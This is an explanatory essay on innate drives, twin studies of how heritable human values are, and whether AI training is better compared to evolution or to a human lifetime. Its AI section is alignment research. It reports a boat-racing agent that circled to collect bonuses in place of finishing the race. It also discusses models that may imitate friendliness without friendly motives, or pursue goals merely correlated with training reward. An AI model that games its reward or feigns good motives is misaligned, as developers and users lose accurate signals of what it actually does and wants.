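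Some evidence from rats is compatible with the idea that a genome can attach a drive to a learned concept. In 2014 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that rats freed trapped strangers of a strain they had lived with, but not strangers of an unfamiliar strain. Rats raised from birth with another strain helped strangers of that strain but not of their own. Experience evidently determined which animals they treated as companions. But Byrnes concedes that rats might help for a simpler reason, such as finding the sound of a happy rat rewarding. He also found no clear evidence that rats go out of their way to harm rats they dislike.

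Byrnes's theory also predicts that people who react weakly to a distant voice but strongly to eye contact will care more about admiration than about other people's welfare. He expects this pattern to be more common in extraverts and thrill-seekers, but he hasn't checked. He suggests that some autistic people show the reverse, because they notice others readily but find eye contact so intense that they avoid it.

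To test the theory, Byrnes proposes that researchers find the innate face detector and trace where its signals go. Any group of cells that receives them could carry the general signal that another individual is present, and he expects to find that signal in or near the preoptic area. A complete wiring map of a mouse brain would make the search easier, and he thinks researchers could produce one within years. Because a map couldn't show that these cells train a predictor, researchers would also have to silence the cells while a young animal is learning about its companions, then test whether it still responds to signs of those companions once the cells are working again.

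## What twin studies of human values show

Byrnes's theory describes circuits that nearly everybody would have, but people differ greatly in how much they care about status, tradition or the welfare of strangers. Researchers comparing identical and fraternal twins have found that these differences are partly genetic. In 2022 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that such findings contradict shard theory, the proposal that people build their values from experience and a few simple rewards. Whether the findings contradict shard theory depends on what a twin study can measure.

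### How the method works

Identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share, on average, half of the DNA that varies between people. Twins of both kinds usually grow up together, so researchers attribute any extra similarity between identical twins to their genes. Røysamb and Tambs report that twins make up about 3% of the population, with roughly two fraternal pairs for every identical pair.

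The usual model divides the variation in a trait into three parts that add up to 1. Heritability, h², is the genetic part. The shared environment, c², is whatever else makes children in the same family alike, such as their parents' income. The rest, e², includes friends that only one twin has, luck and measurement error. Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability: Five Battles*, adds to e² the roughly 360 new mutations that distinguish an average pair of identical twins.

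Researchers then calculate how strongly the twins' scores correlate. A correlation of 1 means that one twin's score perfectly predicts the other's, and 0 means that it predicts nothing. Identical twins share all of the genetic part and fraternal twins half of it, so

r(identical) = h² + c²

r(fraternal) = ½h² + c²

Subtracting the second equation from the first and doubling the result gives the heritability, and the other two parts follow:

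h² = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)]

c² = 2 × r(fraternal) − r(identical)

e² = 1 − r(identical)

In *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath asked German twins aged 7 to 11 how much they resembled people in short descriptions, such as someone who always tries to be polite. Their conformity scores correlated at 0.39 in identical pairs and 0.21 in fraternal pairs of the same sex. Heritability is therefore 2 × (0.39 − 0.21), or 0.36. The shared environment accounts for 0.03 and everything else for 0.61.

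These figures are very imprecise. With only 138 identical pairs and 132 same-sex fraternal pairs, the heritability has a margin of error of about ±0.43. When Kandler and colleagues also included opposite-sex twins and the twins' parents, their estimate for conformity fell to 0.27.

### What the formulas assume

Critics most often question the assumption that identical twins' surroundings are no more similar than fraternal twins'. Parents may dress identical twins alike, and other people may mix them up. But more similar treatment doesn't always violate the assumption. For example, a strong-willed child may provoke stricter parenting, which may make the child anxious. Identical twins are more likely to be equally strong-willed and so to receive equally strict parenting. The resulting similarity in anxiety properly counts as heritability, because it began with the twins' genes. Similar parenting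 violates the assumption only if parents treat twins alike because they know the twins are identical.

Some parents are wrong about whether their twins are identical or fraternal, so researchers can check whether the twins' similarity depends on their DNA or on what their parents believe. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, a leading twin researcher who often criticizes how people use heritability, thinks these tests broadly support the equal-environments assumption. He still advises against taking the second decimal place of an estimate seriously.

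Twins who grew up in different homes offer another check. Bouchard, Wilcox and colleagues gave a personality questionnaire to 71 pairs of adult twins raised apart and 331 pairs raised together. No purely environmental model could explain the results for any personality scale, and identical twins raised apart were nearly as alike as those raised together. However, twins raised apart are rare, and they still shared a womb and usually a culture.

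Parents also tend to resemble each other, which makes fraternal twins more than 50% alike in the relevant genes. The formulas then attribute some of the genetic effect to the shared environment. In Kandler and colleagues' sample, mothers' and fathers' scores correlated at 0.28 for stimulation, the desire for excitement, but only 0.03 for benevolence. Conversely, if a gene has an effect only in certain homes, for example by making children rebel against strict parents, the formulas count the combined effect of gene and home as purely genetic.

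Finally, the formulas assume that the effects of different genes simply add up. Some effects may require two gene variants together. Identical twins always share such a combination, but fraternal twins share it only about a quarter of the time, so they would be less alike than the formulas predict. In the German study, scores for achievement correlated at 0.47 in identical twins and only 0.03 in same-sex fraternal twins. From these figures, the formulas give a heritability of 0.88 and a shared environment of −0.41, which is impossible because a share of variance can't be negative.

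That result could also be due to chance, since opposite-sex fraternal twins correlated at 0.22 for achievement, which implies a heritability of 0.50. To get a clearer answer for personality, Keller, Coventry and colleagues (2005) added 3,241 siblings to a sample of 9,672 twins. For most of the eight dimensions they studied, they estimated that total genetic effects were two to three times as large as additive effects alone.

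### How heritable values are

Most of this research uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged values around a circle. Self-transcendence (concern for other people) lies opposite self-enhancement (power and achievement). Openness to change lies opposite conservation (tradition, conformity and security). A person who ranks one of these highly tends to rank its opposite low.

*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of human values. For most values in most studies, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The statistically significant estimates of heritability ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, which looks higher than the range would if the non-significant estimates were included. The shared environment generally had weaker effects, while experiences that twins didn't share contributed to every value.

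Heritability estimates for a single value can vary widely. *Phenotypic, Genetic, and Environmental Properties of the Portrait Values Questionnaire* (Schermer, Feather and colleagues, 2008) found a genetic contribution to most values in Australian adults, but not to achievement. In the German children, achievement was the most heritable value, at 47%. Lauren Keller and colleagues (1992) studied twins raised apart and estimated that wanting achievement at work was 56% heritable. The studies differed in samples, ages and questionnaires, so none of these figures establishes the heritability of ambition.

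Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, tested 174 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins. The children sorted 20 cartoons, each showing a child doing something such as helping others, by how important that activity was to them. Genetic differences accounted for 47% of the variation in self-enhancement, 31% in conservation and 29% in self-transcendence, but none in openness to change, where the shared environment accounted for 19%.

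Kandler and colleagues, whose twins were up to four years older, estimated that the whole dimension from openness to conservation was 41% heritable. Uzefovsky and colleagues suggest that seven-year-olds have too little freedom to act on any inborn taste for novelty and independence. This is plausible, but only 62 of their twin pairs were identical, so the study could easily have missed a modest genetic effect.

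The same study shows why a low estimate for the shared environment is hard to interpret. Children from religious families valued conservation more than other children did, yet the estimated effect of the shared environment on conservation was zero. If religious upbringing caused the difference, the true effect must be above zero and the sample was too small to detect it. Alternatively, religious parents may have passed on genes that incline their children towards these values. Other studies also find the strongest effects of family in religion. In 2011 Tanya Button and colleagues estimated that the shared environment accounted for 44% of the variation in religious values in adolescence and 37% in young adulthood.

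Kandler and colleagues included the twins' parents to separate what children inherit from what they learn at home. Direct parental influence explained only about 1% of the variation in values on average. For the dimension from openness to conservation, the genetic estimate alone implies a correlation of about 0.25 between parents and children, but the actual correlations were between 0.10 and 0.18. This leaves no resemblance to attribute to parental teaching, unless partly different genes affect values in childhood and adulthood.

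The largest share of the variation, about 65% on average, was e². Some of this was measurement error, since children don't answer such questions consistently. After a correction for unreliable answers, genes explained about a third of the variation and experiences that twins don't share about half. Nobody has identified most of these experiences. In 2000 Turkheimer and Mary Waldron reviewed studies that measured obvious candidates, such as having different friends or being treated differently by parents, and found that these differences explained very little.

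Twin researchers have also studied moral principles. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes work by the psychologist Timothy Bates with 439 identical and 627 fraternal Australian twins. Bates measured two parts of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Wanting to help everyone impartially was 58% heritable, and being willing to harm some people for the greater good was 42% heritable. Largely different genes influenced the two. In an earlier pair of twin studies with 2,020 participants, Zakharin and Bates (2022) found evidence that broad moral concerns, such as those that bind a group together, are heritable.

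Genes could influence whether people agree with utilitarian ideas by affecting their emotions, without encoding the ideas themselves. A person could agree with impartial helping because they feel sympathy easily, and accept harmful means to a good end because the thought of them causes little distress. These studies also rely on questionnaires, and agreeing that one should help strangers is much easier than helping them.

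### Why DNA gives lower estimates

Researchers can estimate heritability without twins by comparing common gene variants across many thousands of unrelated people. They calculate whether people with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar traits. For personality, these estimates are far lower than the roughly 40% that twin studies suggest. In 2025, Ted Schwaba and colleagues found that common variants explained about 5% to 9% of the variation in the five main personality traits, or 10% to 16% after a correction for unreliable questionnaires. They had data on between 600,000 and 1.1 million people for each trait. For political and economic attitudes, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues found in 2012 that common variants could explain about half as much variation as twin studies would predict, though their sample was small for this method.

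Part of the gap arises because these methods miss rare variants. In late 2025 Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues used the complete genomes of nearly 350,000 people in Britain to study 34 traits and diseases, most of them physical or medical. Common and rare variants together accounted for about 88% of the heritability expected from comparing relatives. This is strong evidence that rare variants explain much of the gap for traits such as height. But the comparison was with relatives in general, not identical twins, and the finding may not apply to values.

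For personality, Byrnes instead argues that many genetic effects depend on combinations of variants, which the usual DNA studies can't detect because they add up the effect of each variant separately. If he is right, similarity should fall steeply from identical twins to other relatives. If every effect depends on a pair of variants, fraternal twins should be only a quarter as alike as identical twins, instead of half.

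The German children's scores for benevolence fit this very closely. Identical twins correlated at 0.45, a quarter of which is 0.11. Fraternal twins correlated at 0.12 if they were the same sex and 0.09 if they were opposite sexes, and the average correlation between parent and child was also about 0.11. However, the samples were small, and the same pattern would appear if people treated identical twins more alike. The twins raised apart count against that explanation for personality, but researchers haven't yet settled whether it holds for values.

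Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, objects to treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity that better methods will eventually measure precisely. A trait's heritability differs between populations, and each method measures something slightly different. The DNA studies still give reason to question the highest twin estimates. They also confirm that the genetic contribution isn't zero, without relying on assumptions about how people treat twins.

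### Why a heritable value need not be innate

A trait can be genetically prespecified but barely heritable, like the number of fingers a person has. A trait can also be heritable without being prespecified. Skill at modern mathematics appears to be heritable, but algebra is much too recent for humans to have evolved a specific ability to do it. Genes could affect how easily a person holds several steps in mind or how much they enjoy puzzles, but people learn the algebra itself through schooling. In a society where nobody taught algebra, everyone would be equally unable to do it, and the heritability of the skill would be zero.

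Genes can affect a person entirely through how other people treat them. The sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that despises children with red hair, so that parents neglect them and schools turn them away. Red-haired children would do badly in tests, and a geneticist would find that genes for red hair predicted low scores. In *What Does it Mean for Human Behavior to be Heritable?*, Turkheimer (2024) discusses a headline about the genetics of divorce and warns that "heritable" doesn't mean programmed into the genes. Marriage is a human institution, but a person's temperament can affect how long a marriage lasts.

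Twin studies can test the widespread belief that children get their values mainly from how their parents raise them. Moore and Shenk (2016) therefore go too far in *The heritability fallacy* when they conclude that, because genes influence the development of every human trait, measures of heritability are of little value except in very rare cases. But they are right that heritability doesn't measure how large a part genes play in developing a trait.

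Twin studies can't detect the influence of what a whole society teaches, or of drives that everyone shares. On average, both the German children and their parents rated benevolence at or near the top and power at the bottom. Parents might have taught all the children this ranking very effectively, but a twin study would miss that influence because it didn't make the children differ from one another.

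Heritability estimates from a single country exclude differences between cultures for the same reason. Suppose two equally large countries each have a variance of 100 in how much people value tradition, 40 of it genetic. A twin study in either country would find a heritability of 40%. If the average scores differ by 20 points for purely historical reasons, the combined population has a variance of 200, and heritability across both countries is only 20%. A study within one country would not detect that difference. The fall in English homicide since the Middle Ages is also a historical change in an average, which a twin study in any one period would not detect.

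### Miller's objection to shard theory

Geoffrey Miller's *The heritability of human values* (2022) described shard theory as a relatively blank-slate account. Turner and Pope had written that people build their values on crude, genetically hardwired reward circuitry. Miller took this to mean that everyone has much the same few rewards and that differences in values come from family, culture and the media. He cited a 2015 analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins, which found that traits were 49% heritable on average and that shared upbringing usually had little effect. Food preferences, sexual jealousy, religious belief and political views are all heritable to some extent.

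He also argued that if genes only set up a reward system before birth and experience then took over, heritability should fall with age, but the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Brain scans also show that genes influence the wiring of the cortex, which he thought incompatible with the claim that the cortex starts out randomly wired.

Pope replied that he would also have guessed that values are about 50% heritable, and that the theory rules out only extreme genetic determinism. It doesn't require everyone to have the same reward circuitry. He cited the tame foxes as evidence that such circuitry varies, although the breeding results can't show whether selection changed reward, fear or both. Turner gave mathematical skill as an example of something heritable that the genome doesn't encode. He suggested that genes could affect how fast different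 parts of the brain learn and how their cells initially connect.

In reply to the argument about the cortex, Byrnes pointed out that his hypothesis already allows for innate large-scale wiring. Similarly, engineers choose how the layers of an artificial image-recognition network connect before training, but the network still has to learn what a dog looks like. Genetic differences in the cortex's wiring could make people better or worse at learning certain patterns without giving them ready-made values.

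A theory based on reward might also predict rising heritability. Byrnes imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appealing, but who never hears any as a child. She can't become an authoritarian until she hears them. Pope made a similar point about artificial agents. They act randomly at first, whatever their reward, and their behavior comes to reflect it only through training.

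The learning rule for reward shows how this could work. Suppose half of a population gets a reward of 1 from a type of social contact and the other half, for genetic reasons, gets 0.6. Everyone starts with an expected value of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. After one experience, the two groups value the contact at 0.10 and 0.06. After 30, they value it at about 0.96 and 0.57. If other influences add a constant variance of 0.02, heritability rises from about 2% to 65%, even though no genes have changed and everyone learned the value from experience.

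Differences in learning rate have the opposite effect in this simple model. If everyone gets a reward of 1 but half the people learn at a rate of 0.1 and half at 0.3, the two groups' learned values are 0.27 and 0.66 after three experiences, but 0.96 and 1.00 after 30. Where heritability rises with age, genetic differences in reward are therefore a better explanation than differences in learning rate, unless people have the relevant experiences only rarely or during a short sensitive period.

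It isn't clear how many values become more heritable with age. Intelligence isn't a value, and Miller himself cites an analysis in which the heritability of personality fell slightly with age. But Button and colleagues found that the heritability of religious values rose from 29% in adolescence to 41% in young adulthood.

Miller also rejected Turner's argument that the genome can't attach a fear to the learned concept of death. He pointed out that genes build hearts and spines by processes nobody fully understands, so they might build a fear of death in a way nobody has imagined. He is right that failing to imagine a mechanism doesn't rule one out, but a fear of death poses a problem that a heart doesn't, because the genome would have to locate a concept that the person has learned. Turner accepts that evolution made people avoid death in many situations, and denies only that the genome can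 specify a circuit that responds to thoughts of death and nothing else. Heritability estimates can't show which of them is right, because differences in general anxiety would make the fear of death heritable in either case. A commenter on Miller's essay complained more broadly that heritability can't support the conclusions he wanted to draw.

The twin evidence rules out a theory in which people all start with the same rewards and learning rules and differ only because of upbringing. Turner and Pope say they never held that view. But their replies make shard theory compatible with almost any heritability short of the extremes, so the twin studies don't support it either.

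The weak effects of shared upbringing are a more serious constraint on any theory of learned values. If praise and punishment from parents were the main source of lasting values, children from the same home would resemble each other much more than their genes predict. Values must depend mostly on experiences that siblings don't share, or on differences in how they respond to the same experience. Shard theory can allow for both, but it doesn't specify which experiences matter.

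Miller's objection is strongest for particular values. Differences in the strength of a reward can easily explain why one person is greedier or more sociable than another. It is much harder to identify a reward that would make someone favour obedience to authority, yet twin studies suggest that such attitudes are partly heritable. Byrnes calls this an important open question and is still working on it.

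## Whether AI training resembles evolution or a human lifetime

Nobody has worked out how innate rewards could lead to something as specific as respect for authority. AI developers have a similar problem, because they decide how to train a system but can't predict what goals it will end up with. Some researchers look to humans for guidance but disagree about which comparison to make. Under the evolution analogy, training an AI corresponds to natural selection shaping the human genome. Under the lifetime analogy, it corresponds to one person's learning from birth to adulthood.

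An artificial neural network stores what it learns in its weights, the strengths of the connections between its units. Developers choose a loss L, a number that measures how badly the network did on an example. Gradient descent then changes each weight w slightly in whichever direction reduces the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is how fast the loss rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. If the loss rises by 2 per unit of weight and η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. A large model has many billions of weights, and developers don't choose them individually.

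The argument for the lifetime analogy runs as follows:

1. The genome supplies mainly learning machinery and reward signals.
2. A person's values form during a lifetime of learning under those signals.
3. AI developers choose the architecture and the training signal, and gradient descent fills in the weights.
4. Developers therefore stand where evolution stood, and training stands where a lifetime stands.

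Even if the premises are true, an AI and a person could still form very different goals from similar rewards.

### Pope's case for the lifetime analogy

Quintin Pope, who helped develop shard theory, defended the lifetime analogy in a 2023 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP. In his account, the genome sets the brain's starting state and some simple reward circuits, but very little of this describes behaviour. The brain then learns mostly by predicting what it will sense next, and rewards direct what it has learned towards useful ends. Language models learn in a similar order. They first learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. Developers then make them useful through reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward.

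Pope also thinks that the usual comparison with evolution describes the wrong event. In that comparison, evolution trained humans to have children in the ancestral environment, and humans stopped pursuing this goal once they had contraception. Pope instead regards ancient and modern people as two separate training runs on different data, because each child starts learning afresh, so it is no surprise that they behave differently. A closer match to an AI that goes wrong after training would be a person who grew up on the savannah, moved to a city as an adult and then lost their old values.

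Developers can also test a model partway through training and change the data or the reward if it is learning the wrong thing. Natural selection can't correct a child's learning this way, because it can only make some genomes more common in later generations.

Pope concludes from the analogy that the best way to give an AI human values is to reproduce the process that forms them, because nobody can list everything that people value. He compares this to copying a painting by hand. A photograph captures the colours more exactly, but a hand-painted copy also reproduces things the photographer didn't think of, such as the texture of the brushstrokes.

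A developer who wanted to train an AI by copying a human upbringing would need to know which parts of that upbringing matter. Twin studies suggest that much of the variation in people's values comes from experiences that siblings don't share. Researchers haven't identified most of those experiences, so the developer would have to guess what to include.

### Soares's case for the evolution analogy

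Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects trained AIs to care about things that were only correlated with success in training. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) gives human food preferences as an example. Natural selection favoured genomes that left more descendants, but people don't choose meals by estimating how many descendants each will bring them. Their tastes are complicated, and they enjoy ice cream frozen but not melted.

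Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky made the analogy central to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. When the host of the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares that year why the helpfulness of today's chatbots shouldn't give people hope, he again pointed to human evolution. The book's online supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, acknowledges that gradient descent and natural selection differ, but argues that both blindly adjust a system's inner workings until it behaves as required.

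A critic of the ice cream example replied that evolution shapes only the settings from which minds grow, not the minds themselves. A child comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding, so the liking follows fairly directly from the reward. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues more generally that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy where they need evidence.

Other critics doubt that humans have failed by evolution's standard, since there are about 8 billion people and only a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. That is a fair objection to the claim that evolution's training failed, but it doesn't refute Soares's narrower point, because people have reproduced very successfully mostly without wanting to spread their genes as such.

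A contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* makes a narrower point, that a system trained by reinforcement learning won't necessarily have the goal of maximising its reward, or even know what the reward is. Both the evolution and lifetime analogies support this. A regular at a café, for example, wants the coffee and the company, and may never have heard of dopamine. Pope agrees that GPT-4, a language model trained to reduce its prediction errors, doesn't have reducing them as its goal.

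*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares AI training to selective breeding. Breeders, like developers, have a purpose in mind and can check their results as they go. But checking results may reveal little about motives, since researchers still can't say how much breeding reduced the Siberian foxes' fear of people and how much it increased their fondness for company.

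### Whether the first premise is too simple

Hunger and salt appetite are strong evidence that the genome supplies drives. But the genome also supplies guided learning rules, such as those behind imprinting and taste aversion, and these aren't simply rewards. Pope concedes that a newborn's tendency to look at faces fits neither reward nor prediction. This tendency changes what the baby sees, and so what the baby learns about.

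The first premise therefore needs to include rules about what to learn and when. Developers could supply such rules too, for instance by controlling the order in which a model sees its data, so this doesn't undermine the lifetime analogy. But it suggests that evolution's design was more detailed than theirs. Adam Marblestone told Patel that evolution may have given different brain areas different training signals and switched these on at different stages of development. He said machine learning researchers tend to prefer mathematically simple signals, such as predicting the next word.

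A more serious challenge comes from Anthony Zador's view that the genome encodes circuits that work at or soon after birth. If innate circuits produce much of our behavior, then pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, would resemble evolution, and only the later, shorter stages would resemble a lifetime. Steven Byrnes discusses this idea as "evolutionary pretraining" in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* and rejects it because he thinks the cortex has no useful output until it learns.

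Even if Zador is right, pretraining lacks the genomic bottleneck that he emphasises. A model with 100 billion weights of 2 bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 250 times as much as the human genome, and pretraining changes those weights directly. It can store information in them that no genome contains, such as French grammar and the dates of battles.

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman uses a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to the one Zador's view suggests. He points out that an artificial network is first trained and then used, whereas people's lives have no such division. On this view, a model's weights resemble a genome, which stays fixed while its owner learns. A single conversation would then correspond to a lifetime, because the model can use new information during it without any change to its weights. When a user starts a new conversation,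 a chatbot, unlike a person, no longer has what the user explained in the last one, unless the developer has added some form of memory.

Buckman's comparison fits well on timing but poorly on what is learned, because the weights hold the kind of detailed knowledge that humans acquire after birth. Charlie Steiner, another contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, suggests that evolution could become the better analogy if developers do a lot of meta-learning, in which training produces a system that does much of its learning afterwards.

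### Learning by imitation

The third premise leaves out the training data, which for a language model is mostly text written by people. Byrnes argues that such models get their abilities overwhelmingly from a kind of imitation that occurs nowhere in biology, which he calls "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". A language model's prediction of the next word becomes the next word it produces. A child who hears a new word can predict when other people will say it, but still has to learn to pronounce it and find a reason to use it.

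Learning by imitation and learning from reward can also lead to different behaviour. Suppose that in 70% of a model's training stories, a person who finds a wallet returns it. If the model gives this ending a probability of p, its average loss is

L = −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p)

which is lowest when p is 0.7. The model therefore learns to return the wallet 70% of the time. Now suppose that developers give a reward of 1 for returning the wallet and 0 for keeping it. The average reward is simply p, which is highest when the model always returns the wallet. If they reward keeping it instead, the best p is 0. Imitation reproduces the mixture in the data, while reward pushes the model towards whichever option scores best.

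A language model can therefore act much as people do without having had any of the rewards that made people act that way. This differs substantially from a human lifetime, and also from evolution, because a genome doesn't copy adult behaviour. The difference may be reassuring, since the model starts with a great deal of ordinary human conduct. But the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book points out that nobody has to be drunk to predict what a drunk person will say, and that a system doesn't have to be friendly to imitate friendliness. Friendly output alone doesn't show whether the model has also acquired something like a friendly motive.

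Pope's comparison with the brain helps explain how a model gains knowledge, since brains and models both learn a great deal by prediction. It is less helpful for explaining how a model gets its goals, because in the brain, predicting what someone will do is separate from wanting to do the same.

### Rewards that stop

Human drives act throughout life. A person gets hungry again a few hours after a meal, and hypothalamic circuits may make people lonely in old age as well as in childhood. A deployed language model, by contrast, usually receives no reward, because its developers have stopped changing its weights.

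After ten good visits at a learning rate of 0.2, the café visitor from earlier values the café at about 0.89. If the coffee then becomes worthless, with a reward of 0, ten more visits reduce the value to about 0.10. If the learning rate had dropped to 0 after the first ten visits, the value would stay at 0.89 however bad the coffee became. A model with fixed weights can still detect a change within a conversation, but this doesn't affect how it starts the next one.

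Chen and Macosko note that developers also typically add reward after pretraining, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and its predictions serve as the reward. Pope remarks that it would be absurd for an animal's reward system to switch on only after childhood.

Pope saw a partial remedy in a 2023 experiment by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues, who introduced human preferences during pretraining. In their most successful method, they labelled passages of text as good or bad, so the model learned to produce both kinds and they could then ask for the good kind. This reduced undesirable output more than adding the preferences after pretraining did. Pope compares the labels to the sodium deficiency that made Robinson and Berridge's rats seek out salt. In both cases, a simple signal selects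 among things the system has already learned.

The experiment narrows the difference in timing during training but not after deployment, when the weights are fixed. Fixed weights prevent a model's values from drifting as a person's can under the influence of a drug or a bad crowd, but they also prevent later rewards from correcting a mistake. If developers build systems that keep learning from reward while in use, the lifetime analogy will describe those systems much better than it describes a language model with fixed weights.

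### A pretrained model as an innate starting point

By the time RLHF begins, a model already has strong tendencies, and these affect what the reward can do. In a common version of RLHF, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the model departs from its pretrained behaviour. The best the model can then do is to give each answer y a probability of

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is the answer's probability before RLHF, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the pretrained model gives a rude answer 90% of the time and a polite one 10% of the time, and the polite answer earns 1 more unit of reward. If β is 0.5, the polite answer's probability rises to about 45%. If β is 0.1, it rises to more than 99.9%. An answer that the pretrained model would never give stays at zero in either case.

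For this later training, the pretrained model is much like an innate endowment. It makes some behaviour easy to reinforce and other behaviour almost impossible, just as a border collie's inherited urge to circle sheep makes it easier to train to gather sheep than to drive them away. This gives some support to the view that the two stages of training need different comparisons, although the model's endowment comes from human writing rather than breeding.

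The comparison also depends on how much reinforcement learning the developers do. In 2023, Pope described it as a small addition to pretraining. Developers have since used it much more, especially for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The more a system learns through reinforcement, the less its behaviour has to resemble the human writing it was first trained on.

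### The designer's problem

Byrnes accepts most of the argument for the lifetime analogy but still finds the conclusion worrying. He imagines an intelligent designer, Ev, who created humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have many descendants. She gave them a powerful ability to learn and some sensible drives, such as an aversion to injury, a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore, and then left them alone.

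A designer who had chosen every innate human drive would still have struggled to predict what people would come to care about. People now explore imaginary worlds in video games, avoid walking under ladders out of superstition and take drugs to suppress their innate hunger. AI developers who choose their systems' innate drives could be just as surprised, particularly if those systems invent new technology.

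Byrnes therefore thinks designing the reward function, which determines what counts as rewarding, is an unsolved problem. An AI won't develop good values without a reward function. If developers set the reward of MuZero, a game-playing program, to zero in every situation, it would make random moves forever and never come to care about justice. Byrnes thinks compassion and the desire for justice ultimately come from innate drives, but nobody knows how to write those drives as code.

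Chen and Macosko also think that AI lacks the rich set of objectives that evolution gave the brain. They contrast the chess program AlphaZero, whose reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with the long list of human aversions and pleasures, many of which oppose one another. A single simple objective is easy to satisfy in ways its designers didn't intend. For example, an AI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting bonuses, which scored more than finishing the race. Chen and Macosko suggest that giving AI the right goals may be difficult because of "architectural under-specification", in that developers are trying to direct powerful learners that lack the brain's many objectives.

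Having many drives isn't enough to make a learner safe, however. Chen and Macosko attribute obesity and addiction partly to human drives that no longer suit the environment people live in. Evolution favored drives that helped animals survive and reproduce, including some that promote aggression. A faithful copy of the human set might include a capacity for spite as well as sympathy. Their counts of cell types don't help a developer decide which drives to copy.

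Pope and Byrnes agree that the genome contains no finished values, but they disagree mainly about how specific its rewards have to be. If simple rewards and an ordinary upbringing are enough to make most people care about others, a developer might achieve something similar in an AI without understanding every detail. But if caring depends on a special circuit of the kind Byrnes proposes, a developer who left it out could produce a capable system that was indifferent to people.

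Copying the rewards might not be enough in either case, because different learners can draw different lessons from the same experience. Even the identical artificial agents that researchers raised like chicks learned to recognise objects in different ways. Similarly, the brain and an artificial network could both store their values in learned connections but apply them differently in an unfamiliar situation.

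### Which findings about humans would matter

The strongest evidence against the first premise would be a goal in the cortex that didn't depend on learning. It would mean that evolution supplied some finished values, which would make the comparison between pretraining and evolution more plausible. An innate map of space or an innate sensitivity to certain edges would matter much less, because neither is a goal.

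Finding the circuits behind sympathy or concern for status would help settle the disagreement between Pope and Byrnes. One experiment would be to silence a small group of hypothalamic cells early in an animal's life. If the animal could still recognise its companions but remained permanently indifferent to them, specific social rewards would look essential. If it came to care about them anyway, because they brought food and warmth, simple rewards would look more adequate. The same experiment in adult animals would test whether a learned value survives the loss of the drive that produced it, which bears directly on deployed models. Evidence from hunger suggests that the value may survive in part, since patients still had the same favourite foods after leptin had reduced their hunger. Nobody knows whether a value such as honesty works the same way.

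Estimates of heritability would hardly affect the argument. Whether the heritability of benevolence was 20% or 80%, neither Pope nor someone who believed in innate values would have to change their account of how benevolence develops. For example, Pope suggests that some people may find awe more rewarding than others do, which could make them more religious without any gene for religion.

The weak effect of shared upbringing is slightly more informative, since it is a reason not to assume that similar training produces similar values. But twin studies compare children from fairly ordinary homes, who all have human drives and grow up around people. Rewards, data and the order of learning can differ far more between two AI systems than between any two homes in a twin study.
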